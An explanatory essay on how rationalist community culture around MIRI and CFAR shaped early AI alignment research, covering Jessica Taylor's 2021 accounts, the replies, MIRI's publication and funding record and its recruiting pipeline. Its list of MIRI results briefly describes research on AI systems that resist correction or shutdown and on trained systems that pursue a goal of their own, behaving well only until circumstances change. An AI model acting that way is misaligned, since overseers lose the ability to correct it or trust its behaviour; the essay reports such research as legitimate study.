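# How rationalist community culture affected early AI alignment research

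## MIRI, CFAR and the accounts of 2021

AI alignment research is the attempt to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. In the 2010s, much of the theoretical work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its researchers belonged to the rationalist community, the people and organisations that grew up around the website LessWrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning. Many of them found their jobs, friends and housemates in that community.

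In October 2021 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, published *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, which describes the community there as secretive, frightened of the near future and hard on its members' mental health. Others who had been there disputed or qualified the account. Most of the dispute was about who had suffered breakdowns and who or what had caused them. The culture's effect on research drew less attention, although research was MIRI's purpose.

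### The organisations

MIRI is the oldest of them. Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. By then it worked mainly on the mathematics of aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches human abilities in all areas. Nate Soares became its executive director in 2015.

LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky started in 2009, hosts the Sequences, his long series of essays on probability, bias, the mind and rational choice. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), founded in 2012, ran workshops on reasoning and self-improvement and helped find recruits for MIRI. Anna Salamon led it for much of the period.

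MIRI and CFAR were separate employers, but their staff shared a social life. CFAR's staff ran a summer fellowship for MIRI alongside their own workshops, and people from both organizations met at the same parties and retreats. Taylor recalls spending most of her free time "in the community", much of it on debugging, the local term for a conversation in which one person helps another find and fix mental habits or emotional blocks. She adds that CFAR had no clear boundary, since different events had different guest lists and many important conversations included people who worked for neither organization. Habits of thought could therefore spread from essays to workshops to research offices without anyone adopting them as policy. The lack of clear boundaries also makes evidence about CFAR a poor substitute for evidence about MIRI.

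### Agent foundations and deconfusion

Agent foundations is MIRI's mathematical research on what it means for a system to reason, decide and pursue goals inside the world it reasons about. Most of the difficulty comes from the system being part of that world. An AI system has to model a world much larger than itself, its programmers can copy or alter it, and other agents may read its code and predict what it will do. Textbook decision theory instead treats the agent like a chess player, who is separate from the board and knows every legal move.

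Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in this area, shows how prediction complicates decision-making. A chooser can take two boxes or only the closed one. The open box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if a predictor foresaw that the chooser would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Taking both adds $1,000 whatever the closed box contains, so taking both seems clearly better. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box collect $990,000 on average (0.99 × $1,000,000), while people who take both collect $11,000 (0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000). Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational. Such a predictor is plausible when the chooser is a computer program whose code others can inspect, so a theory of machine decision-making needs an answer to the problem.

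Another problem is how to reason about mathematical facts that haven't been worked out yet. Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. No real machine does. For example, it may have to bet on a distant digit of pi before it has had time to compute it. Taylor counts logical induction, MIRI's work on this problem, among the best research she has done.

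Deconfusion is MIRI's word for research that aims to make a topic clear enough to think about without talking nonsense. By comparison, a child who treats infinity as a very large number can subtract it from both sides of "infinity plus one equals infinity" and conclude that one equals zero. Georg Cantor's definitions in the nineteenth century let mathematicians compare infinite collections without such contradictions. MIRI wanted something similar for words like "goal" and "agent". Its larger ambition, as Taylor described it, was an integrated formal theory of values, decisions, knowledge and self-improvement.

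This kind of work is rarely tested by experiment, and a bad definition of "agent" can go uncorrected for years. The main check is another person reading the argument and objecting to it, so social customs plausibly matter more here than in engineering.

### A short timeline

- **2012–2013:** CFAR begins its workshops, and the Singularity Institute becomes MIRI.
- **2015:** Taylor joins MIRI, turning down a job in machine learning research at Google.
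- **Early 2017:** AI timelines, meaning estimates of when AI will match or exceed human abilities in general, shorten among the leaders of both organisations. Taylor remembers someone at a conference in Asilomar, California, remarking on a "short timelines bug" going around. In the same year MIRI begins a set of mostly unpublished research directions, the 2017 programme.
- **June 2017:** Taylor leaves MIRI. That autumn she has a psychotic episode and spends time in hospital.
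- **November 2018:** MIRI announces that its research is now nondisclosed-by-default: results stay internal unless there is a decision to release them.
- **2020:** MIRI reports limited progress in the 2017 programme, and its research leaders begin to look for more promising paths.
- **September to December 2021:** A run of posts about life in and near the community appears, first about another organisation and then about MIRI and CFAR.

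### What Curzi and Taylor wrote

The other organisation was Leverage Research, which several people from Boston's rationality and effective altruism meetups started in 2011. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.) Leverage's members lived and worked together for years, studying psychology and hoping to make people far more capable, until the original project broke up in 2019. In September 2021 an anonymous writer posted *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, a list of facts that had circulated mostly in private. Zoe Curzi, a former Leverage researcher, followed with a long personal essay, dated 13 October on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site.

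Curzi described a group convinced of its own historical importance. One supervisor told her that Leverage's founder, Geoff Anders, was probably the best philosopher who had ever lived. Trainers did intimate psychological work on people whose funding they influenced and whose houses they shared. In the LessWrong discussion, *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research* (2021), a man who spent a couple of months at Leverage in 2014 vouched for much of this. He also roughly rated how far various organisations distorted their members' sense of reality, giving Leverage about 9 out of 10 and none of the others he had visited, including MIRI and CFAR, more than 7.

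Taylor wrote within days of Curzi, partly to answer a commentator who had said that the established rationalist groups had norms that prevented what Curzi described. That claim seemed "definitely false" to Taylor. Her October post goes through Curzi's headings in order and reports something similar at MIRI or CFAR for most of them. Colleagues were not supposed to ask each other about their projects. Leaders pressed her to accept that AGI was close, and discouraged her from publishing a forecast that might hasten it. People said the world would have had no real chance without Yudkowsky. Debugging was mostly done by people with more standing on people with less. Taylor developed severe scrupulosity, an obsessive fear of doing wrong or causing harm.

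Taylor qualifies her criticism in the post. She rejects "cult" as the main charge because she thinks ordinary companies also do their employees a lot of damage. MIRI put less time pressure on staff than Leverage did, and she had no trouble with an overfull calendar. She thought most of CFAR's techniques were not bad. She had accepted lower pay to work at MIRI because she believed its problem mattered more than anything she could work on at Google, and because the Sequences had drawn together people who cared about getting abstract questions right. Research there extended their conversations into rigorous mathematics, and for a time she found it great fun. After everything that followed, she wrote that she was "not sad" to have chosen MIRI over Google or academia, and she saw no reason to think either would have been better for her career or her intellectual well-being.

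On 18 December Taylor published a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*. An infohazard is information thought likely to cause harm if it spreads, and the title treats exposure to it as a risk of the job. Taylor's work included thinking about disasters, among them the remote possibility of an AI that tortures people on a vast scale. By her account, this subject matter was less of a problem than its combination with rules and pressures against talking, when the facts needed to judge whether the rules made sense were themselves secret. The post says more about research than her first one did, and argues that MIRI put secrecy ahead of a decent pace of progress and that neither outsiders nor staff could check the organisation's claims about itself.

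### The replies

Soares accepted that Taylor was honestly reporting what she remembered, but said she had misconstrued several conversations. Salamon at first said that the post expressed her views, but later agreed with colleagues that Leverage had been considerably worse. *Occupational Infohazards* quotes her conceding that she had hoarded information at CFAR to keep more control over people. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger in the community, attributed the breakdowns to the circle around Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI. Taylor and Vassar both reject this explanation.

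Judging by the scores, Alexander's comment changed how readers received the post. LessWrong users vote posts and comments up or down, with established users' votes counting for more. Taylor reports that her post stood above +200 before Alexander replied. By mid-December it had fallen to +61, while his comment had reached +382. She concluded that readers thought he had discredited her. That is a natural reading, but the scores are also consistent with others. Some commenters were angry because they felt the post had drawn attention away from Curzi and the people hurt at Leverage. A single score also mixes the judgement that a post is wrong with the judgement that it is unhelpful. LessWrong's moderators evidently saw this problem, because they used the December post, with Taylor's agreement, to test separate votes for overall quality and for agreement, as *Experimental Two-Axis Voting* records.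 Although the scores are decent evidence of where the community's sympathies lay in late 2021, they are poor evidence of what had happened at MIRI in 2017.

### How reliable the witnesses are

Taylor saw MIRI's research office first-hand until she left in June 2017. She was technically able, and Soares named two pieces of her work there that he admired. She knew CFAR through friends and as a guest at its events, and she marks several of her statements about its internal affairs as hearsay, inference or vague memory. She places the worst period between 2017 and 2019, mostly after she had left. MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy about seventeen months after her departure, and she was an outsider for most of the 2017 programme.

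Taylor was also a partisan. She has called herself a "dissident" in the disputes of 2017, and she tried to form a breakaway group after failing to get through to CFAR. She wrote four years later, and had a psychotic episode near the start of that period. Her October post also borrows its headings from Curzi's essay, which she says helped "to prompt my memory", and writing under someone else's headings tends to bring up memories that fit them.

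Taylor was nonetheless careful. She included facts that weakened her case, labeled much of her guesswork, and added corrections from her critics to the text. Soares said she had misunderstood him, but did not accuse her of dishonesty. She had reported him as saying that "we" must carry out a certain plan to save the world. He replied that by "we" he had meant humanity, and that the plan was only his best concrete idea so far, one in which he had no great confidence. He added that they had regularly misunderstood each other in this way before she left. A reader can believe both accounts, so when a claim rests on a single remembered conversation, Taylor's report is fairly reliable evidence of what she understood, but not of what the speaker meant.

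Taylor's critics had interests of their own. Soares had been her boss and still ran MIRI. Most others who defended MIRI and CFAR were staff, former staff or friends. Alexander had known many of the people involved for years, and he wrote that he lacked hard evidence for all of his points. Salamon's concessions deserve more weight than any of the denials, because they damaged her reputation and that of an organisation she had led. But they concern CFAR much more than MIRI's mathematics. She had also discussed the history with Taylor and Taylor's friends during 2021, so her account and Taylor's are not fully independent.

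Staff turnover explains some of the disagreement without anyone being wrong, because two honest witnesses may have worked with almost entirely different colleagues at CFAR. In the discussion of Curzi's essay, a former employee listed CFAR's staff from memory. The list has six full-time people in October 2015, just before two more arrived, and nine people, three of them part-time, in October 2018. Only Salamon and one other person from the original six were still there in 2018.

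A researcher who had spent three contented years at MIRI and moved on had little reason to post about it, and one who was still there could not have answered the charge of low output by describing unpublished results. Their silence tilts the public record towards complaint. But Taylor says she kept quiet for years largely because she was afraid, and others may have stayed quiet for good, which would tilt the record the other way. Nobody knows how many people stayed silent for either reason. By March 2023 Bloomberg had covered the story for general readers, and *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg News* quotes its claim that Taylor's experience "wasn't an isolated incident". Several bad experiences are enough to support that claim, but they don't show how common such experiences were or how much they reduced research output.

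MIRI itself announced its secrecy policy and reported that the 2017 programme had made little progress, so accepting these points does not require trusting either side. The remaining disagreement is over whether the secrecy policy had anything to do with the limited progress.

### How a norm can change research output

Whether a custom is pleasant doesn't determine whether it harms research. To affect output, it has to change something about the work, and there are four obvious places where it could.

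Rationalist culture can affect who does alignment research. Taylor came to MIRI because she had reached many of the Sequences' conclusions by herself and wanted colleagues who took them seriously. This kind of selection brings in people willing to spend years on questions that universities mostly ignored. It also tends to bring in people who already agree with one another, and it leaves out able mathematicians who never came across LessWrong or disliked its tone.

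A group's beliefs can change what its researchers work on. A group that expects AGI within ten or fifteen years will drop projects that need thirty, and one that considers certain results dangerous will avoid them or pursue them in private. Any of these choices may be right. The record should show a change of subject or a gap in publications around the time the belief changed.

Agent foundations looks most vulnerable in how quickly it finds errors, because people, rather than experiments, catch most of its mistakes. Anything that reduces the number of informed readers or makes objections harder to raise lets bad ideas last longer. The 2017 programme ran for about three years before MIRI called its progress limited. That is not obviously slow for basic research, where a single doctorate often takes longer, so it is hard to judge without an estimate of how soon a more open group would have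 noticed the limited progress.

Finally, a norm can change how long people stay. In a field this small, much of the knowledge is unwritten, and a newcomer may need a year or more to reach the open problems. Taylor left after about two years. If the culture drove out people like her, the field lost the papers they would have written and the help they would have given others. But people also leave research jobs for money or family, or because they stop believing in the project, and a departure counts against the culture only if the person would otherwise have stayed.

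## What MIRI's research produced before and after 2017

MIRI published about a dozen technical papers a year from 2013 to 2016, and about two a year from 2018 to 2021. Its spending more than quadrupled between 2016 and 2020. People who think the culture harmed the research have to explain this pattern, as do people who think it made no difference. The 2017 programme took the largest share of MIRI's effort in the later period, but no paper on MIRI's publication list presents the programme's results, so the public record consists of the work MIRI did before the programme and alongside it.

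### The main public results

These are the best-known results, dated by their first appearance.

- **2014:** *Robust Cooperation on the Prisoner's Dilemma* proves that programs able to read each other's source code can safely cooperate in a game where standard theory recommends betrayal. *Corrigibility* asks how to build an AI that lets its makers correct it or shut it down.
- **2015:** *Reflective Oracles* deals with agents that try to predict each other. Each has to simulate the other simulating it, so the calculation never ends. Benya Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano described an imaginary device that answers questions about programs which can consult the same device. It avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random.
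- **2016:** Taylor's *Quantilizers* proposes an AI that doesn't look for the highest-scoring action. It picks at random from, say, the best tenth of the actions a trusted person might take. Its expected harm is then at most ten times that person's.
- **2016:** *Logical Induction* gives a definition of reasonable belief about unproved mathematics, and an algorithm that meets it.
- **2017:** *Functional Decision Theory*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, tells an agent to choose as if it were fixing the output of a mathematical function, wherever that function runs. In Newcomb's problem the predictor has already run the same function, so the agent takes only the closed box.
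- **2018:** *Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, restates MIRI's research agenda as one difficulty, which is how to describe good reasoning by an agent that is part of its world. It began as slides and blog posts and became a paper in February 2019, according to MIRI's *Revisions*.
- **2019:** *Risks from Learned Optimization* points out that training may produce a system with a goal of its own, which merely happened to coincide with good performance during training. Such a system could behave well until the situation changed.
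- **2020:** Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe a situation as a grid, with a row for each thing an agent could do, a column for each way its environment could be, and the resulting world in each cell. The theory relates the many ways of dividing one world into agent and environment.
- **2020:** Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is for reasoners whose hypotheses may all be wrong. It replaces single probability distributions with sets of them, and judges a plan by its worst case within the set.
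- **2021:** Garrabrant's finite factored sets offer a way to work out which of several variables came first in time from the statistical relations between them.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant, Soares, Taylor and two colleagues, is the clearest example of successful research at MIRI. The paper turns the problem of betting on mathematics that a reasoner hasn't worked out yet into a question about a market. In the summary on MIRI's *Research* page, each mathematical statement is a stock, and a share pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's probability for a statement is the price at which it will both buy and sell shares, so a reasoner who thinks a statement is 50% likely to be true trades at 50 cents. A slow but reliable proof process keeps settling statements, and shares in the true ones pay out.

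A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profit from its prices. A strategy is efficient if a computer can run it in polynomial time, meaning that the work it does each day grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days elapsed.

Suppose the statements say that particular distant digits of pi are 7. About one digit in ten is a 7 in every long stretch that people have computed, but a reasoner who hasn't computed these digits keeps pricing the statements at 0.30. A trader sells one share in each statement for $0.30 and later pays out $1 if the digit is a 7. The payout averages $0.10, so the trader gains about $0.20 per share. A single sale can lose at most $0.70, so a trader with $7 can have ten sales open at once and wait for the proofs before selling more. The strategy is simple, its losses can't exceed $7, and its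 gains grow for as long as the price stays at 0.30. The definition rules this out, so the price has to move. If it dropped to 0.05, the same trader could buy shares and gain about $0.05 on each. Only a price near 0.10 gives neither buyers nor sellers a steady profit.

The limits on traders' computing power and credit both matter. A trader with unlimited computing power could calculate every digit and buy only the sevens, and no reasoner of limited speed could withstand that. If its credit were unlimited, a trader could keep raising its stakes after each loss until it came out ahead.

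The algorithm in the paper simulates a growing collection of trading strategies, each with a budget. Each day it works out what they would jointly buy and sell at any given prices, then looks for prices at which their combined trades can make almost nothing. A fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for showing that markets have equilibrium prices, guarantees that such prices exist. The paper also derives many other properties from the one definition. For instance, the prices settle into consistent probabilities in the long run, and they come to reflect simple patterns among statements before anyone has proved those statements.

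The result concerns the long run and sets no useful bound on how long a price can stay at 0.30. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, claimed only that it gives "at least a clue" about why people say "probably" when they discuss mathematics. But an outsider can check the definition and the proofs without knowing anyone at MIRI or sharing its views about AI.

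### Papers, staff and money

The table shows a rough count of MIRI's papers by the year each first appeared, based on its publication list, alongside the spending in its tax filings, taken from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. The staff figures are calculated from MIRI (2019), a fundraising post that reported eight more researchers than two years earlier and a ninth due in February 2020, for a total of 20. The technical column excludes forecasts, histories, surveys, general essays and work on governance, though a few papers could reasonably be counted as technical or not.

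| Year | Papers listed | Technical papers | Research staff at year's end | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 22 | 11 | – | $0.70m |
| 2014 | 17 | 12 | – | $0.95m |
| 2015 | 14 | 12 | – | $1.65m |
| 2016 | 12 | 12 | – | $1.76m |
| 2017 | 7 | 6 | about 11 | $2.12m |
| 2018 | 2 | 2 | about 14 | $3.66m |
| 2019 | 3 | 3 | about 19 | $6.05m |
| 2020 | 1 | 1 | 20 (in February) | $7.72m |
| 2021 | 2 | 2 | – | $6.81m |
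| 2022 | 0 | 0 | – | $5.33m |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 | – | $6.88m |
| 2024 | 3 | 0 | – | $6.51m |

MIRI's output of technical papers held steady until 2016, halved in 2017 and then nearly stopped, so the decline in technical work did not start long before the events Taylor describes. The total number of papers fell every year from 2013 to 2018, but the early drop was in forecasts, surveys and introductions to the subject. These made up half of the 2013 papers, and MIRI mostly gave them up as it turned to mathematics.

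MIRI spent about $5.1 million from 2013 to 2016 and listed 65 papers. From 2018 to 2020 it spent about $17.4 million and listed six. Not all of the extra money bought research time. In 2018 MIRI spent about $170,000 on interns and about $300,000 on securing and fitting out a new office, according to its review of that year. It also ran eight recruiting workshops for computer scientists and raised some salaries that had been far below market rates. MIRI (2020) expected to spend slightly over $7.4 million in 2020, a little less than its tax filing later showed. Part of that year's increase went on moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic. The new programme also needed engineers, who are expensive. The best-paid employee in 2019 was Edward Kmett, a well-known developer of the programming language Haskell, who earned about $430,000, nearly three times Yudkowsky's salary.

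Most of the fall came from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, who started the 2017 programme from their own ideas. At least one of them wrote or co-wrote 39 of the 72 papers listed for 2013 to 2017, but none of them contributed to the eight listed for 2018 to 2021. MIRI published ten fewer papers a year after 2016, and these three accounted for about seven of the ten. Papers by everyone else fell too, from five a year in 2015 and 2016 to an average of two. This looks more like a decision to do different work in private than a general loss of ability to do research. Garrabrant, who stayed with agent foundations, wrote or co-wrote five of the eight later papers, so MIRI's public output had come to depend heavily on one person.

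### What the counts leave out

After November 2018 the count is a poor guide to how much research MIRI was doing, because MIRI's default was not to publish most of it, including much of the work outside the 2017 programme. MIRI warned in 2020 that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

Researchers had also moved from papers to posts on LessWrong and the related AI Alignment Forum. The publication list has two papers for 2018, but MIRI's review of that year mentions about thirty write-ups, many of them short mathematical notes. Infra-Bayesianism, which MIRI counted among its two most interesting pieces of public work in 2020, appeared as posts and isn't on the list. So some of the drop in papers reflects a change of format. The change still matters because posts don't have to pass peer review, and academics outside the community are less likely to find them.

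Other results appear never to have been published. Soares wrote in 2018 that he had stumbled on a solution to the original tiling problem, which asks how an agent can trust a successor that reasons at least as well as it does. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", but added that he was no longer putting much time into writing papers. The publication list contains no such paper. The 2018 review also mentions that Sam Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen had a version of logical induction in more standard probabilistic terms but had not yet written it up.

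The list can also overstate MIRI's output, because it includes work by people who were not on its research staff. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote one of the two 2018 papers, worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and was a MIRI research associate. *Risks from Learned Optimization* has five authors, of whom only Garrabrant was on MIRI's research staff. Evan Hubinger was an intern there at the time, and the other three were outside collaborators. But outsiders also contributed to papers before 2017. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), for example, had a lead author from the Australian National University. Excluding outsiders' work would therefore shrink the record for both periods.

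MIRI's public research on agent foundations made less progress in 2018 than Garrabrant, who led the work, had predicted. At the start of the year he predicted progress in five areas, on a scale where 1 meant limited, 2 weak to modest and 3 modest. He scored the results a year later, more than two years before Taylor's posts. Decision theory got a 2 where he had predicted a 3, and the study of how agents can model a world larger than themselves got a 1 where he had predicted a 3. A third area got a 1 where he had predicted a 2, and the other two matched his prediction of 2. More of the research had stayed private than he expected, and MIRI cautioned that the scores did not measure its progress as a whole.

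### The 2017 programme

Most current AI is trained with gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a vast array of numbers so that the system makes fewer errors. It works even when nobody understands how the finished system reaches its answers. MIRI doubted that anyone could reliably align an AGI made this way, and the first aim of its 2017 programme was to find a replacement. Soares said the researchers wanted new foundations for optimisation that people could inspect and steer from the start. They didn't expect the replacement to be as fast or efficient as existing methods.

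The programme also aimed to find parts of thinking that could be made transparent without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI, and to run software experiments on deeper alignment problems than any researchers had yet put into a computer. Much of the code was in Haskell, whose strict rules about types of data suit people who like to reason about programs mathematically. The programme was also meant to solve a staffing problem. Agent foundations had needed a rare kind of mathematician, but Soares believed the new work could make good use of capable engineers from many backgrounds.

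The leaders' confidence lasted for most of the programme's life. In 2018 Soares wrote that none of those involved expected the research "to die soon". The 2018 review called progress steady and significant, though slower than MIRI would have liked. By December 2019 Soares was disappointed at how much time he had spent clearing up his own confusions, but he still expected exciting results reasonably soon. His example of progress was the realization that order theory, a branch of mathematics, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated.

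A year later he wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope to keep it as their main work. He did not settle on a cause, but they stopped partly because progress seemed too slow for how soon they thought AGI might arrive. MIRI did not declare the underlying ideas false. Some staff, including Soares, still had hope for the theory, and several kept trying to rescue it. Others left MIRI or turned to new experiments.

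The leaders had been judging the work largely by whether they felt less confused. Soares acknowledged in 2018 that concrete demonstrations gave only weak support to the claim that the research was reducing confusion, so the case rested mostly on abstract argument. Feeling less confused may be a fair guide for a mathematician who will soon have to write down a proof, but it is a much weaker one when there is no proof to write and few informed outsiders can examine the work. The reports from 2018 and 2019 are therefore good evidence that the researchers were sincere and hopeful, but little evidence of whether the approach was working.

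### Taylor's claim about good publications

Taylor wrote in 2021 that MIRI had produced "many fewer good publications since 2017". She also thought its private research was unlikely to match its earlier public work, though she acknowledged that her disillusionment might have made the change look bigger than it was.

She is plainly right about the number of publications, but it's less clear whether there were many fewer good ones. Of the results described above, four date from 2015 to 2017 and five from 2018 to 2021, which is nearly the same number per year. Other readers would choose different results, but good public work continued on any reading of the record. *Risks from Learned Optimization* gave the field much of its vocabulary for describing systems that learn the wrong goal, and probably reached more machine learning researchers than anything MIRI had published before.

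Two things support Taylor's view. MIRI had roughly twice as many researchers by early 2020 as at the end of 2017, so even if it kept producing good results at the same rate, each researcher produced fewer. The later results are also mostly frameworks or clearer statements of problems, whose value depends on what others do with them. None settles a question MIRI had already posed as cleanly as logical induction did. Taylor is not a neutral judge, since she co-authored three of the four earlier results, but MIRI's own assessment of the 2017 programme supports her doubts about the largest part of its private work.

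### Outside assessments

The most thorough outside review came in 2016, just before the change, when Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, examined five papers and results that MIRI had chosen as its best from the previous 18 months. It asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, since this would show what extra money might buy. Two of the funder's four technical advisers read each of the four written papers, and eight outside academics, seven of them professors, provided further reviews. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The reviewers and staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

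Most of the reviewers thought the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, except for a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on software that reasons about its own proofs. They disagreed sharply about another paper. Open Philanthropy compared the output to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. The advisers agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains large neural networks by gradient descent, led to transformative AI within 20 years. This is the most damaging of their doubts, because deep learning has driven AI progress ever since.

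MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made substantial progress. That may well have been true of such unfamiliar work, but it also meant that no practical review could have shown MIRI to be wrong. The review was also unluckily timed, because MIRI had not yet written up the fifth item, logical induction, and had asked the funder to keep it confidential. Dewey and Christiano assessed it from a presentation, and no outside academic saw it. Two of the four papers sent to outsiders were earlier attempts at the same problem, and logical induction made them largely obsolete within months.

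Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. Its reasons for giving included MIRI's early work in drawing attention to the alignment problem and the chance that its own assessment might be mistaken. It worried that MIRI had little contact with academia and almost no practical experience of machine learning, apart from one recent hire, Taylor, who left the following year.

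In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI much more, $3.75 million over three years. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), it explained that a highly regarded machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of *Logical Induction*. Its advisers were still sceptical on balance, but it now seemed much clearer to Open Philanthropy that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. A single strong public paper had persuaded the funder where MIRI's explanations had failed a year earlier. This is the best evidence in the record of how publication could help MIRI.

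Later grants are much less informative about the research. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) describes an award of about $2.65 million over two years. The funder said that it saw the pros and cons much as before, and set the amount by combining the judgements of a committee on effective altruism. It gave the same explanation for a further $7.7 million in 2020. Neither statement mentions a new technical review. MIRI (2020) said that the new grant and the rest of the 2019 award covered about 60% of its expected budget for 2020 and 2021. Its funding had grown while it produced less work that outsiders could check. These grants are evidence that people close to effective altruism trusted MIRI, but not independent evidence that the unpublished research was good.

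Individual donors did their own assessments. In *2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity*, Larks, who writes under that name on the EA Forum, compared the 2016 output of several organisations with their budgets. Larks called *Logical Induction* "a very impressive paper" and judged that hardly anyone outside MIRI would have produced most of MIRI's work. This was one person's reading of published papers, and Larks admitted to not following the mathematics in one of them. In a later review, Larks described MIRI as a long-shot bet on its own view of the future, but "basically irreplaceable" on that view.

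Larks also objected to the personal ties that Open Philanthropy had disclosed in 2016, and thought analysts should not share a house with the people they assess or date their coworkers. In a community this small, few people both understood the work and had no friends at MIRI. Such ties would normally make a review kinder, so they make Open Philanthropy's unfavourable verdict more credible, but not the favourable judgements of later years.

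### From research to policy

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan, while supporting agent foundations and what was left of the 2017 programme on a smaller scale. It had enough money, having received nearly $26 million in contributions in 2021, more than three times what it had spent the year before. In 2023 it made policy and communications its main priorities, ahead of research, because its leaders had lost hope that technical work would succeed in time, and because officials and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than those leaders expected. Malo Bourgon, previously its chief operating officer, became chief executive. At least one staff member publicly disagreed with the new priorities, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best.

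MIRI's publication list reflects its new priorities. After two years with no papers, it has seven for 2024 and 2025, all on governance. Their subjects include what tests of AI systems can establish and how an international agreement might stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. On its research page, MIRI describes alignment as "a fairly small part" of its activities. Garrabrant and Demski were still on the payroll in 2024, but the list has no new paper by either after 2021. In March 2026 MIRI published a post on how countries could verify that others were keeping to an AI agreement, a subject its governance team had first written about in 2024.

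## Recruiting and training researchers through the community

MIRI nearly doubled its research staff between the end of 2017 and early 2020, and CFAR did much of the work of finding candidates. The standard route began with Yudkowsky's essays on LessWrong. A reader might then attend a CFAR workshop, followed by a summer fellowship or a workshop for computer scientists, and finally get a trial or a job at MIRI. People could skip steps, and by 2019 a programmer could start at a later one without having heard of LessWrong.

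### From the essays to a job

CFAR acknowledged at the end of 2013 that its earliest workshops had worked only for people who had already read the Sequences. By then, its satisfied guests also included people with no background in rationality, among them a local politician, a police officer and a Spanish teacher. The usual workshop was a $3,900 retreat of four and a half days for about 25 people, who shared a house with the staff, took classes during the day and talked into the evening. In *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025), CFAR counted about sixty retreats of various kinds between 2012 and 2020.

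The classes taught small, named techniques. A trigger-action plan ties a new habit to a specific cue. For example, a mathematician might resolve to check the step whenever the word "clearly" appears in a proof. In double crux, two people who disagree look for a question whose answer would change both their minds.

A CFAR employee who was leaving as the organization's emphasis changed recalled that from 2015 to 2018 most of its effort went into programmes that were not meant to recruit for MIRI. Staff did look for promising guests, and CFAR ran the MIRI Summer Fellows Program specifically to attract such people.

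Some CFAR staff started AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a series of workshops, as a more or less separate project. It grew into one of the two or three most important things CFAR did. MIRI paid the direct costs and lent researchers to help run it. In its May 2019 newsletter, CFAR told computer scientists that they could apply without previous experience of AI risk or rationality. A member of the workshop staff, commenting on CFAR's 2025 announcement, said that most or all participants had first passed a technical interview. He described the workshop as part of an extended job interview, in which MIRI and the participants assessed each other and the participants picked up some of the culture.

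Recruiting took up researchers' time. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on MIRI's unpublished research, said in November 2019 that he split his week about equally between technical work and recruitment or outreach. He handled admissions to AIRCS, taught there, and did most of MIRI's technical interviews for engineers. He also managed grants for people who wanted three months to study machine learning before moving into AI safety, and once led a road trip along the East Coast to meetups of Scott Alexander's readers.

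In October 2021 a LessWrong commenter guessed that CFAR was about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI. Salamon replied that this had been true for the last few years but no longer was, and another reader took her to mean 2018 to 2020. She was agreeing with the commenter's rough guess, so the figure shouldn't be read as a share of staff hours or spending. CFAR's funding is consistent with her answer. According to *What's going on at CFAR?*, a fundraising post from December 2025, a large majority of CFAR's donations before 2020 came from people worried about AI, who gave because it recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in some other way. In July 2016 Open Philanthropy, which had doubts about MIRI's research, gave CFAR $1,035,000 over two years, according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. That was about twice its grant to MIRI the same year.

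Few CFAR participants went on to work at MIRI. About 1,900 people attended a CFAR programme of at least four and a half days, and MIRI had 20 research staff in early 2020. Even if all 20 had attended, they would have made up about 1% of participants. Other participants moved to Berkeley, gave money or started organisations. CFAR says its participants included co-founders of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI.

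Salamon explained in 2021 that AIRCS did not return after the pandemic mainly because MIRI had dropped the research programmes it was hiring for. The heaviest recruiting had therefore served the 2017 programme, whose results MIRI kept private. Most of these recruits could not publish their work, so outsiders cannot judge them by their papers.

### What MIRI gained

Salamon estimates that when she began working on AI risk in 2008, about twenty people worldwide worked on it, doing the equivalent of perhaps five full-time jobs. Universities weren't training anyone for the field. A mathematician hired from an ordinary department would have needed months to see how Newcomb's problem related to software, and might well then have decided that the whole subject was a mistake. A recruit who had read the Sequences already knew the vocabulary and believed that the problem was urgent and neglected.

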